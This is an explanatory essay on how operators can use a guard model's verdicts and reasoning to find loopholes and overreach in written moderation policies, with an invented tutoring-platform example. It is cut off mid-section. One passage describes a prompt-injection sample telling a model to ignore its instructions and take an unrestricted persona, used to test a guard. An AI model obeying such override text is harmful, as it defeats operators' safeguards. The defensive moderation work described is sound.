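# Using a guard model's explanations to find and fix faults in an operator's written policy

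## Operators, written policies and guard models

A guard model, or guard, is an AI model that reads a set of rules and a piece of content and decides whether the content breaks the rules. The content may be a social media post, a message between customers, or a chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. The operator is the business, community or developer that runs the service, and its policy is the set of rules it has written in ordinary language. The guard returns a verdict of violation or no violation, sometimes with the number of the broken rule. Many guards also produce an explanation, either a reasoning trace that comes before the verdict or a short rationale for human readers.

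Written rules often have gaps and often forbid things their writers never meant to. A guard model's explanation seems like a good place to look for these faults, because it is supposed to show how the text alone led to the verdict. It is much less clear whether such explanations help people write better rules.

### Two rules and two surprises

Take an invented company that matches school students with private tutors and carries the messages between them. Its policy contains two rules:

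- Rule 1: Users may not share contact details.
- Rule 2: Users may not discuss payment outside the platform.

The company has these rules because its staff can monitor conversations between adults and children only on the platform, and because it earns its fee only when families pay for lessons there. Real tutoring companies have similar rules. MyTutor's *What is disintermediation?* bars tutors from taking messages, lessons or payments off the site, partly because nobody monitors communication elsewhere.

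A student posts in a study group that the exam results are late and includes the number of the exam board's public helpline. The guard blocks the post under Rule 1. Its rationale is that the post contains a telephone number, a telephone number is a contact detail, and Rule 1 forbids sharing contact details. This reasoning is hard to fault, but the person who wrote Rule 1 was thinking of tutors' and students' own numbers and didn't write that down.

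The same week, a tutor writes to a student, "I use the same name on the photo app." The guard allows the message, on the rationale that it contains no phone number, email address or postal address. The student can now find the tutor's account in seconds, and the company can't see what they say to each other there. Rule 2 doesn't cover the message either, because the tutor doesn't mention money.

The company's staff would call both verdicts wrong. The helpline verdict follows from the policy's text, so the text needs work. It is harder to tell whether the guard or the text is at fault for the photo-app verdict. PMT Education's *Can I share my contact details with clients?* lists social media accounts as contact details, and under that definition the guard made a mistake. But Rule 1 doesn't define the term, so a fair reader could include social media accounts or leave them out.

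Nor can a reader tell from the text what the company wants. Tutorful, another real platform, lets tutors and students exchange contact details by hand after the first paid lesson. An operator with Tutorful's intention and one with PMT Education's could both start from Rule 1 as written, but they would need to fix it differently.

### How the rules reach the machine

Older moderation systems learned from labelled examples and did not take a rule like Rule 1 as input. In the traditional pipeline described in *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), specialists write guidelines, human annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the number of hand-picked examples in the thousands. The classifier infers the boundary from what the examples on each side have in common.

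This made changes expensive. To stop tutors from passing on their photo-app names, the company would have had to collect such messages, pay people to label them, and retrain. Palla and colleagues add that relabelling old data after a guideline changes is often impractical, so labels from the old and new rules end up mixed together.

The slow route did have one advantage. A badly worded sentence could do only limited damage, because people with common sense interpreted it before it affected the machine. Most annotators who saw the helpline post would probably have marked it harmless, whatever the guideline said, and their labels would have outweighed those of a few colleagues who read the guideline literally. Palla and colleagues describe this as redundancy, in which the large number of labels evens out individual misreadings.

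Other operators used a classifier whose categories somebody else had chosen. One was Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) called it the de facto classifier for toxic content. Jigsaw will switch it off on December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool. A toxicity score would not catch the tutor's message, which was polite.

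Fixed categories don't suit every operator. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shieldstral* that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform, yet most existing guards label it the same way in both places. Of the eleven guards they compare, five accept a policy from the operator at the time of use, and the other six keep the categories from their training.

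Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the newer arrangement policy-as-prompt. The operator puts the policy and the content into the prompt, the text input of a large language model, and the model applies the policy to the content. The operator changes the policy by editing the text. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, for this use. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so the approach is attractive more for its flexibility than for its accuracy.

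The policy author's wording now takes effect directly, and there is decent evidence of how much it matters. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models four versions of the policy of Bluesky, a social network. The shortest version (242 words) only named and described the forbidden categories, while the fullest (3,014 words) added principles, detailed rules and exceptions. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 1. On randomly chosen posts, the best model scored 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

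The study is limited evidence about Bluesky itself, because the researchers labelled the posts themselves and took the detailed rules from a moderation vendor that Bluesky uses. They did so because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. But the effect is in the same direction as in the helpline case. A model given only a category name flags too much, and adding exceptions reduces the over-flagging.

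Giving a guard a written policy does not guarantee that it will follow it, though. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PolicyShiftGuard* by showing each model the same image under a policy that permits it and under another that forbids it. Their score gives credit only when the model handles the switch correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 45.5. Llama Guard 4, a guard that Meta trained on its own list of categories, scored 1.6. A small model that the researchers trained on such pairs scored 72.1, so much of the weakness seems to come from training rather than from the task itself.

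Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 was similarly resistant to a written policy when classifying Bluesky posts. Its F1 on random posts was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with the full Bluesky policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Rewriting Rule 1 for a guard of this type may therefore have little effect on its verdicts.

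An operator can also supply past decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues also tested this, and the best model did almost as well with examples as with the written policy (0.59 against 0.60), at nearly three times the cost. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes that operators change policy by updating the labels on a library of precedents, because even minor changes in wording can alter decisions about the same content. This avoids some of the difficulties of drafting, but it leaves tutors and students with no written rule telling them what the platform allows, so most operators will presumably still need written rules whichever method they choose.

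### Policy writers become engineers, and the reverse

At the tutoring company, a safeguarding officer might write Rule 1 and a developer might paste it into the guard's prompt. Palla and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt merges these jobs, which were separate under the old pipeline. The officer now has to know something about how models respond to phrasing. The developer is now drafting policy, even when only tidying the prompt, and usually has no training in it. Palla and colleagues expect a new occupation, the "AI policy translator", to emerge between the two roles.

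Tidying a policy's wording counts as drafting because it can change how a model applies the policy. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted playlist requests typed by users of a music platform under differently styled versions of one policy. Moderators had already labelled the requests by category. A version with altered punctuation and a version with more concise phrasing had nearly the same average accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897), but they produced different predictions for some of the same requests, and accuracy within individual categories shifted. A developer who checked only the average would miss these changes. The experiment used one small and now dated model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current guards, but an average can hide changes in their predictions too.

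Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, think the merger loses something that better drafting can't restore. Human moderators draw on their knowledge of the community and argue over edge cases, whereas a prompt has to convey all of that nuance in its wording. They also worry that communities will start to phrase their rules around a model's misreadings, until the guidelines are written to suit what the model can process. They conclude that prompts alone are inadequate for governing a community, and that models should assist human decisions rather than replace them. The paper doesn't test these claims experimentally. Still, the worry about phrasing applies to any attempt at repair, because Rule 1 also has human readers, and a version with three pages of definitions might produce excellent verdicts but be useless to a fifteen-year-old.

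OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and that the results include gaps in protection and overly broad filtering, the same faults as in the photo app and helpline examples. For this reason, OpenAI published six ready-made policies in March 2026 for developers whose products teenagers use, covering subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, and others helped with the drafting, but OpenAI still offers the policies only as a starting point for developers to adapt. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, which contains the policies, pairs each one with test cases and advises developers to run them before using any edited version.

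### The repair loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of a procedure for finding and fixing faults in a first draft of a policy. Policy experts label a small set of examples by hand, and the model labels the same examples from the policy text without seeing the experts' labels. Where the two disagree, the experts ask the model for the reasoning behind its label, look for ambiguity in the policy, clarify the wording, and run the model again. OpenAI estimated that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, but that figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't measure how much the model's reasoning contributed.

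For the helpline post, the loop has five steps:

1. **Text.** The company gives the guard Rule 1: "Users may not share contact details."
2. **Verdict.** The guard blocks the post. The company's staff, whose intention the rule is meant to express, say it should have gone through.
3. **Explanation.** The guard's rationale is that a telephone number is a contact detail.
4. **Diagnosis.** The safeguarding officer concludes that the rule fails to separate users' own details from public ones.
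5. **Revision.** The officer changes the rule to "Users may not share their own or another user's contact details", and the guard judges the post again.

The new wording should allow the helpline, but it doesn't fix the problem with the photo app. It also creates a new gap, because a student is now allowed to post the number of a friend who has no account. The company therefore repeats the process.

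Diagnosis is the difficult step, because a bad verdict can come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both, and Palla and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell which. The model can also change while the policy stays the same. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its verdicts with those of the human moderators. Between the March and June 2023 versions of the model, the share of moderator-removed comments that it caught in the median community fell from 63% to 40%. The rules and comments were the same for both versions, so a moderator who responded by rewriting the rules would have misidentified the cause.

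The explanation is supposed to help at this point, but it isn't strictly necessary. Shieldstral, the guard that Calvi and colleagues built, is a decision model that returns a score and writes no reasoning. An operator could compare such scores with the staff's labels, guess at the cause of each mismatch, edit the policy, and try again. For the helpline post, the cause is easy to guess because only the phone number could have triggered Rule 1.

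The verdict on the photo app message doesn't show why the guard let it pass. The guard may have treated a username as something other than a contact detail, in which case the policy needs a definition. It may have failed to connect "the photo app" with a social network, which might call for a different guard. Or it may have passed the message because the tutor never spelled out the name, in which case the policy needs a clause about hints. A true explanation would save the safeguarding officer much trial and error. A plausible but false one would be worse than none, because the officer would fix words that had nothing to do with the verdict. When OpenAI described its procedure in 2023, Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* doubted that the model would answer accurately when a reviewer asked it why. Explanations are worth including in the procedure only if authors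 who read them repair their rules better than authors who see only the verdicts and the correct answers.

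## Loopholes, overreach and other faults in written rules

Three sets of messages help to separate faults in the tutoring company's policy from faults in its guard:

- *I* is the set of messages that the policy's author wants forbidden (the intention).
- *W* is the set that the text forbids (the written rule).
- *E* is the set that the guard flags (enforcement).

Overreach is everything in *W* that is not in *I*, such as the post with the exam board's helpline. A loophole is a message in *I* that is not in *W*. Guard error is any difference between *E* and *W*, whether the guard flags a message the text allows or passes one the text forbids.

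### A week of 10,000 messages

Suppose the company carries 10,000 messages in a week. Its safeguarding officer would want 200 of them blocked. The policy as written forbids 260, and only 150 messages are in both groups, so the text has 110 cases of overreach and 50 loopholes before any guard reads it. The guard flags 90% of the messages that the text forbids and 1% of the rest. On average, this is the result:

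| Forbidden by | Messages | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and text | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Text only (overreach) | 110 | 99 | 11 |
| Intention only (loopholes) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Neither | 9,690 | 97 | 9,593 |

The guard wrongly flags about 196 messages, 99 because of overreach in the policy and 97 because of guard error. It misses about 65 messages that the officer wanted blocked, 50 because of loopholes in the policy and 15 because of guard error.

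In 11 cases the text forbids a harmless message but the guard fails to apply the text, so the officer gets the verdict she wanted. A guard that followed the text perfectly would block all 110 harmless messages that the text forbids, instead of 99, although the total number of bad verdicts would still fall from about 260 to 160. Perfect wording with the same imperfect guard would reduce the total further, to 118. With some other starting numbers, replacing the guard would help more than fixing the wording, but in every case overreach blocks more harmless messages when the guard follows the text more closely.

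The officer can't work out this breakdown from verdicts alone. A rival company could have a policy that forbids exactly the 200 messages its staff want blocked, but a worse guard that catches 67.5% of violations and flags 2% of everything else. That guard would also wrongly flag 196 messages and miss 65. Both companies would therefore get the same totals when they compared their guard's verdicts with gold labels, the correct answers set by the people whose intention the rule is meant to express. Yet the officer's company needs a new policy, while the rival needs a new guard. To find out which is needed, somebody has to compare the messages with the policy's wording, or read an explanation of how the guard did so.

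Wrong flags are also easier for staff to find than misses. They make up well over half of everything flagged, and the people whose messages the guard blocked may complain. The 65 misses are scattered among almost 9,700 passed messages, so an employee who read 500 of those would expect to find about three. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about overreach, and may loosen its rules without noticing the loopholes this opens.

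All this assumes that the text clearly covers or excludes each message, but Rule 1 ("Users may not share contact details") leaves open whether usernames count. That makes the tutor's photo-app message a contested case, meaning that the policy can reasonably support either verdict. Suppose 30 of the 50 loophole messages are of this type. If "contact details" excludes usernames, the 65 misses consist of 50 loopholes and 15 guard errors, but if it includes them, the misses consist of 20 loopholes and 45 guard errors. The guard's verdicts are the same on both readings, so nothing settles whether the 30 misses are loopholes or guard errors until the company decides whether usernames are contact details.

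### How wording goes wrong

Programmers have long had to build systems from somebody else's prose, and requirements engineering, the field that studies how to work out and write down what a system should do, has a detailed vocabulary for the ways in which prose fails. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, cover software requirements and legal contracts together, because both have to be precise and to anticipate every contingency. They divide linguistic ambiguity into four broad classes, which can overlap. The examples here are rules that a tutoring company might write:

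| Class | Rule | Competing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word has several meanings | "Users may not share accounts." | Lending someone a login, or posting the name of a social media profile |
| Syntactic: the grammar allows several structures | "Users may not discuss payment outside the platform." | A ban on where users talk, or on how the payment they discuss takes place |
| Semantic: the logic is open although the words and grammar are clear | "All tutors may not offer discounts." | No tutor may, or not every tutor may |
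| Pragmatic: the meaning depends on context that leaves it open | "Tutors may not message students after they cancel." | The tutor cancelled, or the student did |

The company's Rule 2 is an example of syntactic ambiguity, because "outside the platform" can attach to "discuss" or to "payment". Berry and colleagues call this attachment ambiguity and illustrate it with "The police shot the rioters with guns", where either the police or the rioters may have had the guns.

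If the phrase modifies "discuss", Rule 2 forbids only off-platform conversations about payment. The guard reads only messages on the platform, so it could never find a violation. A tutor could write "pay me in cash and I'll take off ten per cent" in the company's own chat without breaking the rule.

If the phrase modifies "payment", the rule catches that offer, but it also catches a tutor who tells a parent that the company doesn't allow cash payments, because the tutor is discussing payment outside the platform. This reading overreaches somewhat, while the other leaves a very large loophole. Changing the rule to "Users may not offer, request or arrange payment outside the platform" avoids most of both problems.

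Vagueness is a different problem. A vague term has borderline cases that no amount of investigation settles. A rule against "excessive" messaging would be vague, as is the example Berry and colleagues give, whether a man 1.8 metres in height is tall. They also distinguish general words, which clearly cover many possibilities. "Cousin" covers men and women, and a speaker can use it without having either in mind.

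"Contact details" is both vague and general. It is vague about whether usernames count, which causes the trouble with the photo app. It is general about whose details they are, so it clearly covers the exam board's helpline. The handbook sets generality aside because whether it causes confusion depends on what the writer and reader expect. This omission is unhelpful for a policy author, since a clear word that covers too much is a common cause of overreach.

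The officer probably left out "their own" because it seemed too obvious to write down. Berry and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that writers tend to omit what seems self-evident to them. Readers then fill the gap without noticing it, which Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. Their best example is a requirement to shut off some pumps "if the water level remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could be the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum over those four seconds. The engineers silently chose the minimum. Because the tank had large, rapid waves, the water could be dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Berry and colleagues admit that they saw no ambiguity either, because nobody had told them about the waves.

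Checking each sentence on its own will miss two other faults, conflicts between rules and missing cases. If the company adds a rule that tutors must give distressed students a helpline number, a tutor who obeys it breaks Rule 1. A program can detect some conflicts like this once somebody has translated the rules into logic. The policy also has a missing case, because it doesn't cover hints such as "search for my name and the town". Rewording the existing sentences won't reveal that gap.

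Until an operator fixes an ambiguous rule, it could handle contested messages by applying a traditional principle of contract law, which interprets an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. In the photo app's case, this would let the tutor's message through, since the company could have written a definition and didn't. The principle is fair to users, but it was made for disputes between contracting parties, and a company responsible for children's safety might reasonably hold the message for a human to check.

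### Checking the guard and checking the rule

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, which here means that the guard follows the policy. Validation checks that the specification matches what its owner wanted. If the guard blocks the exam helpline because the policy's wording requires it, the guard passes verification on that message, but the policy fails validation.

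A system that meets its specification works as intended only if the specification captures the intention. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes verification as checking that a system works as intended, which it equates with meeting the specification. The paper also recommends that every task description come with a way to test the answers, such as inputs with known correct outputs. This helps to separate checking the system against its specification from checking the specification against the intention. For a policy, the test could be a collection of messages with gold labels, as long as the officer bases the labels on what she wants and not on the policy's text.

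Gold labels alone still can't separate the causes, because comparing them with the guard's verdicts tests *E* against *I* without checking the policy's text. The company could label each message twice, once for what it wants and once for what the policy forbids. The text needs work if the two labels differ, and the guard needs work if they agree but its verdict doesn't match them. Someone who didn't write the policy should supply the second label, because the officer will tend to read her intended meaning into Rule 1.

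Berry and colleagues list several ways to detect ambiguity. An author can translate the text into a formal language, search it for known patterns, compare how different people interpret it, or ask a reader to report back what they think it means. They consider the last two perhaps the most effective but also the most expensive. They take a simple version from the software engineer Alan Davis, which is to ask ten people what a sentence means and treat any disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, though they note that an eleventh person may still find another meaning.

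A guard's rationale is similar to having a reader report back how they interpreted a rule, and it takes almost no effort to get. The guard is also what applies the rule, so its interpretation matters even when no human would share it. But agreement between the officer and the guard doesn't show that the text is clear, since tutors and students may read it differently.

### Reading for faults

Engineers have traditionally inspected specifications for faults by having several people read the document and record defects. Telling them to read carefully doesn't work especially well. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues gave each reader a role and a matching task. The tester wrote tests for every requirement, the designer drafted a design, and the user wrote a manual. They hoped that a narrow responsibility would make each person read more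 deeply, and that the three perspectives together would cover the whole document.

The tester's instructions are easy to apply to a moderation policy. For each requirement, the tester asks whether there is enough information to write a reasonable test, whether another requirement would give a contradictory result for a similar test, and whether an implementer might interpret it differently. A person who has to invent ten messages for Rule 1, some allowed and some forbidden, will soon have to decide whether a username counts, which they might never consider if they only checked that the rule sounded right.

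Basili and colleagues tested the method on professional developers at NASA, who searched for defects that the researchers had planted in specifications. In the June 1995 run, with 14 developers, three-person teams using their usual method found 48.2% of the defects in documents about a cash machine and a car park, while teams with assigned roles found 62.4%. On documents from NASA's own field, the figures were 79.3% and 85.3%. In a pilot the year before, the gain was smaller on the cash machine and car park documents, and there was almost none on NASA's.

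These teams never met; the researchers pooled the defects that individuals had found separately. Everyone also used the usual method first and the new one two days later, so practice may explain part of the gain. Individuals did poorly with either method. On the general documents in the 1995 run, a single reader found about a quarter of the defects with the usual method and about a third when given a role. An operator whose policy has one author and one reviewer can expect many faults to remain.

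Experiments disagree on whether readers find more defects when they are given a particular type to look for. Basili and colleagues report that in Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, readers with such assignments did about 35% better than others, while a general checklist was no better than reading without a method. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the comparison independently and found no advantage for the assignments. In both experiments, meetings after the individual reading did not raise the number of defects detected. For a policy author, inventing test messages from a tutor's or a student's point of view still seems worth trying, because the messages are useful as tests even if adopting the role adds nothing.

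### Searching for suspicious words

Software can also search for wording that often causes trouble. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) defines a requirements smell as a sign of a possible quality problem, with a specific location in the text and a specific way to detect it. The idea comes from programming, where duplicated code, for example, is called a "code smell". A smell may be harmless, so a person still has to judge it.

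The tool Smella looked for eight smells based on an international standard for requirements, including subjective words ("user friendly"), unclear pronouns, superlatives and negative statements. One smell is called "loophole", but it covers escape phrases such as "as far as possible". That is much narrower than a loophole in the sense of a message that the rules permit but their author wanted to forbid.

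In more than 250,000 words of documents from three companies and a university course, Smella reported about 44 findings per thousand words. On average, 59% of its findings fitted the definition of the smell (precision), and it found 82% of the smells that people identified by hand (recall). Precision ranged from 96% for subjective language to 26% for vague pronouns. The figure for pronouns was low partly because the documents were in German, whose grammar often makes clear which noun a pronoun refers to.

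When Femmer and colleagues discussed 20 findings with practitioners at one of the companies, the practitioners considered 65% of them relevant and said they would act on half. They hadn't been aware of 45% of the problems, so the tool does find faults that people miss in their own writing, and it takes little effort to use.

But the 82% is a share of smells, and many faults don't produce a smell. Smella would probably flag Rule 1 for the word "not", as it would nearly every rule in a policy of prohibitions, but miss "contact details", which is not subjective, a comparison or an escape phrase. Femmer and colleagues consider it impossible to automatically detect missing or incorrect information about the subject matter unless someone first formalises the concepts involved. Both faults in Rule 1 are of this kind, because finding them requires knowing about exam helplines and photo apps.

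Language models may not be reliable at finding ambiguity in a written policy. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models clear programming requirements and ambiguous versions of the same requirements, and asked whether each was ambiguous and, if so, why. Precision stayed around 50%, because the models called many clear requirements ambiguous. If half the requirements were ambiguous, a model could reach that figure by answering "ambiguous" every time. The models also had trouble locating the ambiguity, and a policy author needs to know where it is.

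A more promising design compares how different simulated readers interpret the same text. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) gave models background knowledge at novice, intermediate and expert level, and looked for requirements that these simulated readers interpreted differently. On two specification documents, the best of four models, GPT-4o-mini, reached a recall of 0.75. Applied to Rule 1, this design would compare how a new student, an experienced tutor and a child-safety specialist would understand "contact details".

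The models in both studies were small or are now well out of date, and current ones may be much better at this. But a stronger model won't solve the whole problem, because a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence. The policy's author needs to know which second meanings would change the verdict on messages people actually send.

### Faults that drafting can't remove

Legal philosophers have argued that some of these faults are unavoidable in general rules. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called the problem open texture. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't determine whether it applies to roller skates or a toy car. A longer definition moves the uncertainty to the words of the definition. The company could write that contact details include "any identifier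 that lets another person reach the user elsewhere", but it would still be unclear whether that covers the name of the café where a user works on Saturdays.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer described how even a clearly worded rule can cover both too much and too little for its purpose. A rule picks out an easily recognised feature that usually goes with what its author cares about. For example, a restaurant that wants to protect its customers from disturbance puts up a sign forbidding dogs. The sign keeps out a calm dog that would bother nobody, but it doesn't keep out other sources of noise and mess.

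Rule 1 works the same way, using "contact details" as a convenient stand-in for ways of escaping the staff's monitoring. The policy could instead state its purpose directly and forbid "anything that moves a conversation to a place where staff can't see it". This would reduce overreach and loopholes, since it would permit the helpline and forbid the photo-app username. But it would also lead to more contested cases, because the guard would have to judge what counts as moving a conversation, and a tutor couldn't tell in advance whether mentioning a public lecture she is giving would break the rule.

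In his 1958 debate with Hart, Lon Fuller asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would forbid patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. He thought that nobody can apply a rule sensibly without considering its purpose, even where the words seem plain. By that standard, Rule 1 never forbade the exam helpline, and a guard that blocks it has misapplied the rule.

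This disagreement affects how a guard should read a policy. A guard that reads for purpose will avoid some silly verdicts, but it has to guess the purpose from a policy that may not contain it, and when it guesses well, it hides the overreach from the people who could fix it. Schauer defended rules because they make decisions predictable and limit the discretion of people whose judgement there is reason to distrust. That seems a good reason to prefer fairly literal guards while their judgement remains uneven, and to state the purpose in the policy to help them interpret it. Literal reading will still cause some overreach, which the policy's author then has to find and correct.

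### When the author hasn't decided yet

The scheme of three sets assumes that the intention exists before anybody looks at messages, but often it doesn't. Hart argued that rule-makers can't settle everything in advance because they don't know which cases will occur and their own aim is partly indeterminate. A council that bans vehicles from a park has chosen peace over traffic, but it still has to choose between peace and children enjoying electric toy cars when that question first comes up.

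Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write criteria for a language model's output and grade examples as good or bad. In the task provided, the model extracted entity names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't fully determine such criteria before they judge outputs.

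The drift took two forms. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns.

Another criterion prohibited hashtags. If a tweet mentioned Nike only as "#Nike", one participant wanted the tool to reject any output that included Nike, even without the hash symbol. Another participant objected only to the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. Similarly, two tutoring companies can start from the same Rule 1 and want different things.

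The study probably overstates how undecided a typical policy author is. Most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied, so they had no prior stake in how the model treated hashtags. A safeguarding officer knows she wants adults and children to stay where staff can monitor them, even if she has never thought about usernames. Still, her purpose doesn't decide every case. She might well need to see the café message before forming a view on it. Leaving the rule open until then would otherwise be sensible, but the guard has to give a verdict today.

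The two forms of drift should be treated differently. Authors discover loopholes by adding criteria after seeing new kinds of messages, and a repair process should encourage this. Relaxing a criterion because the model keeps failing it may be a sensible correction of an unrealistic standard, or it may be giving up. The officer could see the guard pass one username after another, each with a reasonable-sounding rationale, and come to feel that usernames were never a serious problem. In the invented week, that would remove 30 messages from *I*. Loopholes would fall from 50 to 20 and misses from 65 to 35, although nobody had changed the policy or improved the guard.

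To guard against this, the officer can label messages before she sees the guard's verdict, and write down a reason whenever she later changes a label. She needs to be able to change labels because the wish to be consistent can distort grading. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade while believing it was good, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

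## What a guard's explanation contains

Once the safeguarding officer has written down her own label for the helpline post, she can run the post through the guard. Suppose the company uses gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two versions, 120b and 20b, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model is more than a year old, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor. OpenAI wrote its March 2026 teen-safety policies for it, and in August 2026 Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* still listed it in a collection run by ROOST, a non-profit that provides open safety tools.

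### One call, step by step

The policy goes into the system message, the part of a prompt that holds a developer's standing instructions, and the content goes into the user message. Groq, which hosts the model, gives a complete example in its documentation, *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The example policy forbids prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. It contains definitions, a list of violations, a list of safe content and four worked examples with answers. The example content is a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and take on a persona with no restrictions.

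The model reasons before it answers. The answer in Groq's example has three fields: a 1 for "violation", the category "Direct Override", and a one-sentence rationale about the new persona and the request for unrestricted behaviour. The policy doesn't define "Direct Override". The term appears only in a worked example, and the model seems to have copied it from there. The policy lists commands to ignore instructions and role-play meant to bypass restrictions as separate violations, and the answer doesn't identify which one the model found. To learn which rule the guard applied, an author can number the rules and ask for the number.

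Software then acts on the answer. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a library that adds a line to the operator's policy so that each reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The library stores the whole reply, including the reasoning, as the explanation. It records no score, because the model gives a verdict without a calibrated probability. If the library can't find a verdict in the reply, it marks the content as failing the check and records a parsing failure. An officer who overlooks that record could rewrite a rule because of a formatting problem.

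Developers can also set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and OpenAI says the choice depends on the use and the acceptable delay. More effort doesn't necessarily give better verdicts. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the 20b model on six datasets. At low effort, it wrote about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per item in 8 seconds, and its average F1 was 90.5 out of 100. At high effort, it wrote about 1,600 tokens in 63 seconds, and its F1 fell to 82.0. The researchers were comparing the model with their own guard, and the cause of the drop isn't clear, but a long trace is not a reason for an officer to trust a verdict more.

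OpenAI's launch post includes a diagram of the process. The policy and the content enter the model, which produces its reasoning and then a decision. A loop labelled "policy iteration" leads back to the policy. The legend lists developer input, user input and model output, but the diagram doesn't include gold labels. A developer who followed it literally could read persuasive reasoning, decide that the verdict was right, and leave a bad rule alone.

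### The trace and the rationale

A free reasoning trace is the guard's working, with no fixed order or length. gpt-oss-safeguard follows the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. According to its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI did not directly optimise the reasoning of the released models. It therefore did not train the trace to be complete or easy to read, and it warns that the trace can contain invented content. OpenAI intends the raw trace for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to general users.

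The rationale, which a tutor might receive with a blocked message, is the last field in Groq's format, after the verdict. Language models write text in order, so the model has already written its verdict when it starts the rationale, which can justify the verdict but not change it.

The helpline post shows how much a rationale can leave out. The guard's was simply that Rule 1 forbids contact details and a telephone number is one. An invented trace for the same verdict might run as follows, read down the left-hand column:

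| Trace | What the line contains | What the officer can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| "The post gives an exam board's helpline number and tells students to ring it about late results." | An account of the message | The guard understood the post |
| "Rule 1 is relevant: users may not share contact details." | The clause cited | She should look at Rule 1, not Rule 2 |
| "A phone number is a contact detail." | The meaning given to "contact details" | The guard classified the number by its type, not its purpose |
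| "The rule does not limit whose details it covers, so an organisation's details count." | The assumption supplied | She never wrote down whose details she meant |
| "An exception for public helplines would be reasonable, but the policy has none." | The alternative rejected | An exception is one possible repair |
| "Violation of Rule 1." | The verdict | It differs from her label |

The rationale contains only the clause and the meaning the guard gave to "contact details". The officer agrees with both, so the rationale doesn't show her where her reading differs from the guard's. The assumption and the rejected alternative do show this, and they suggest different repairs to the policy.

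Her first revision, which limited Rule 1 to users' contact details, deals with the assumption but doesn't protect the number of a friend who has no account. An exception for public helplines would allow the exam board's number and still protect the friend's. The exception needs careful wording, because if it covered all "public numbers", a tutor could put a private number on a website and share it freely.

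A real trace may not contain those two lines. Berry and colleagues found that people resolve ambiguities without noticing, and a guard may do something similar. If it assumes that any phone number counts but doesn't state this, its trace will just be a longer version of the rationale. A verdict may therefore depend on an assumption even when the trace states none.

The operator controls the answer's format, so the officer can ask for what is missing. She could add fields for the rule number, the meaning given to the key term, any assumption, and the best argument for the opposite verdict. She should treat the last field with some caution, because a guard told to supply a counterargument will supply one whether or not one affected its verdict. Palla and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt's style can alter verdicts, so she should also check that the extra fields haven't changed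 the verdict she wanted explained.

### Traces with fixed stages

Some guards have such fields built in. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, designed a structured trace with three stages:

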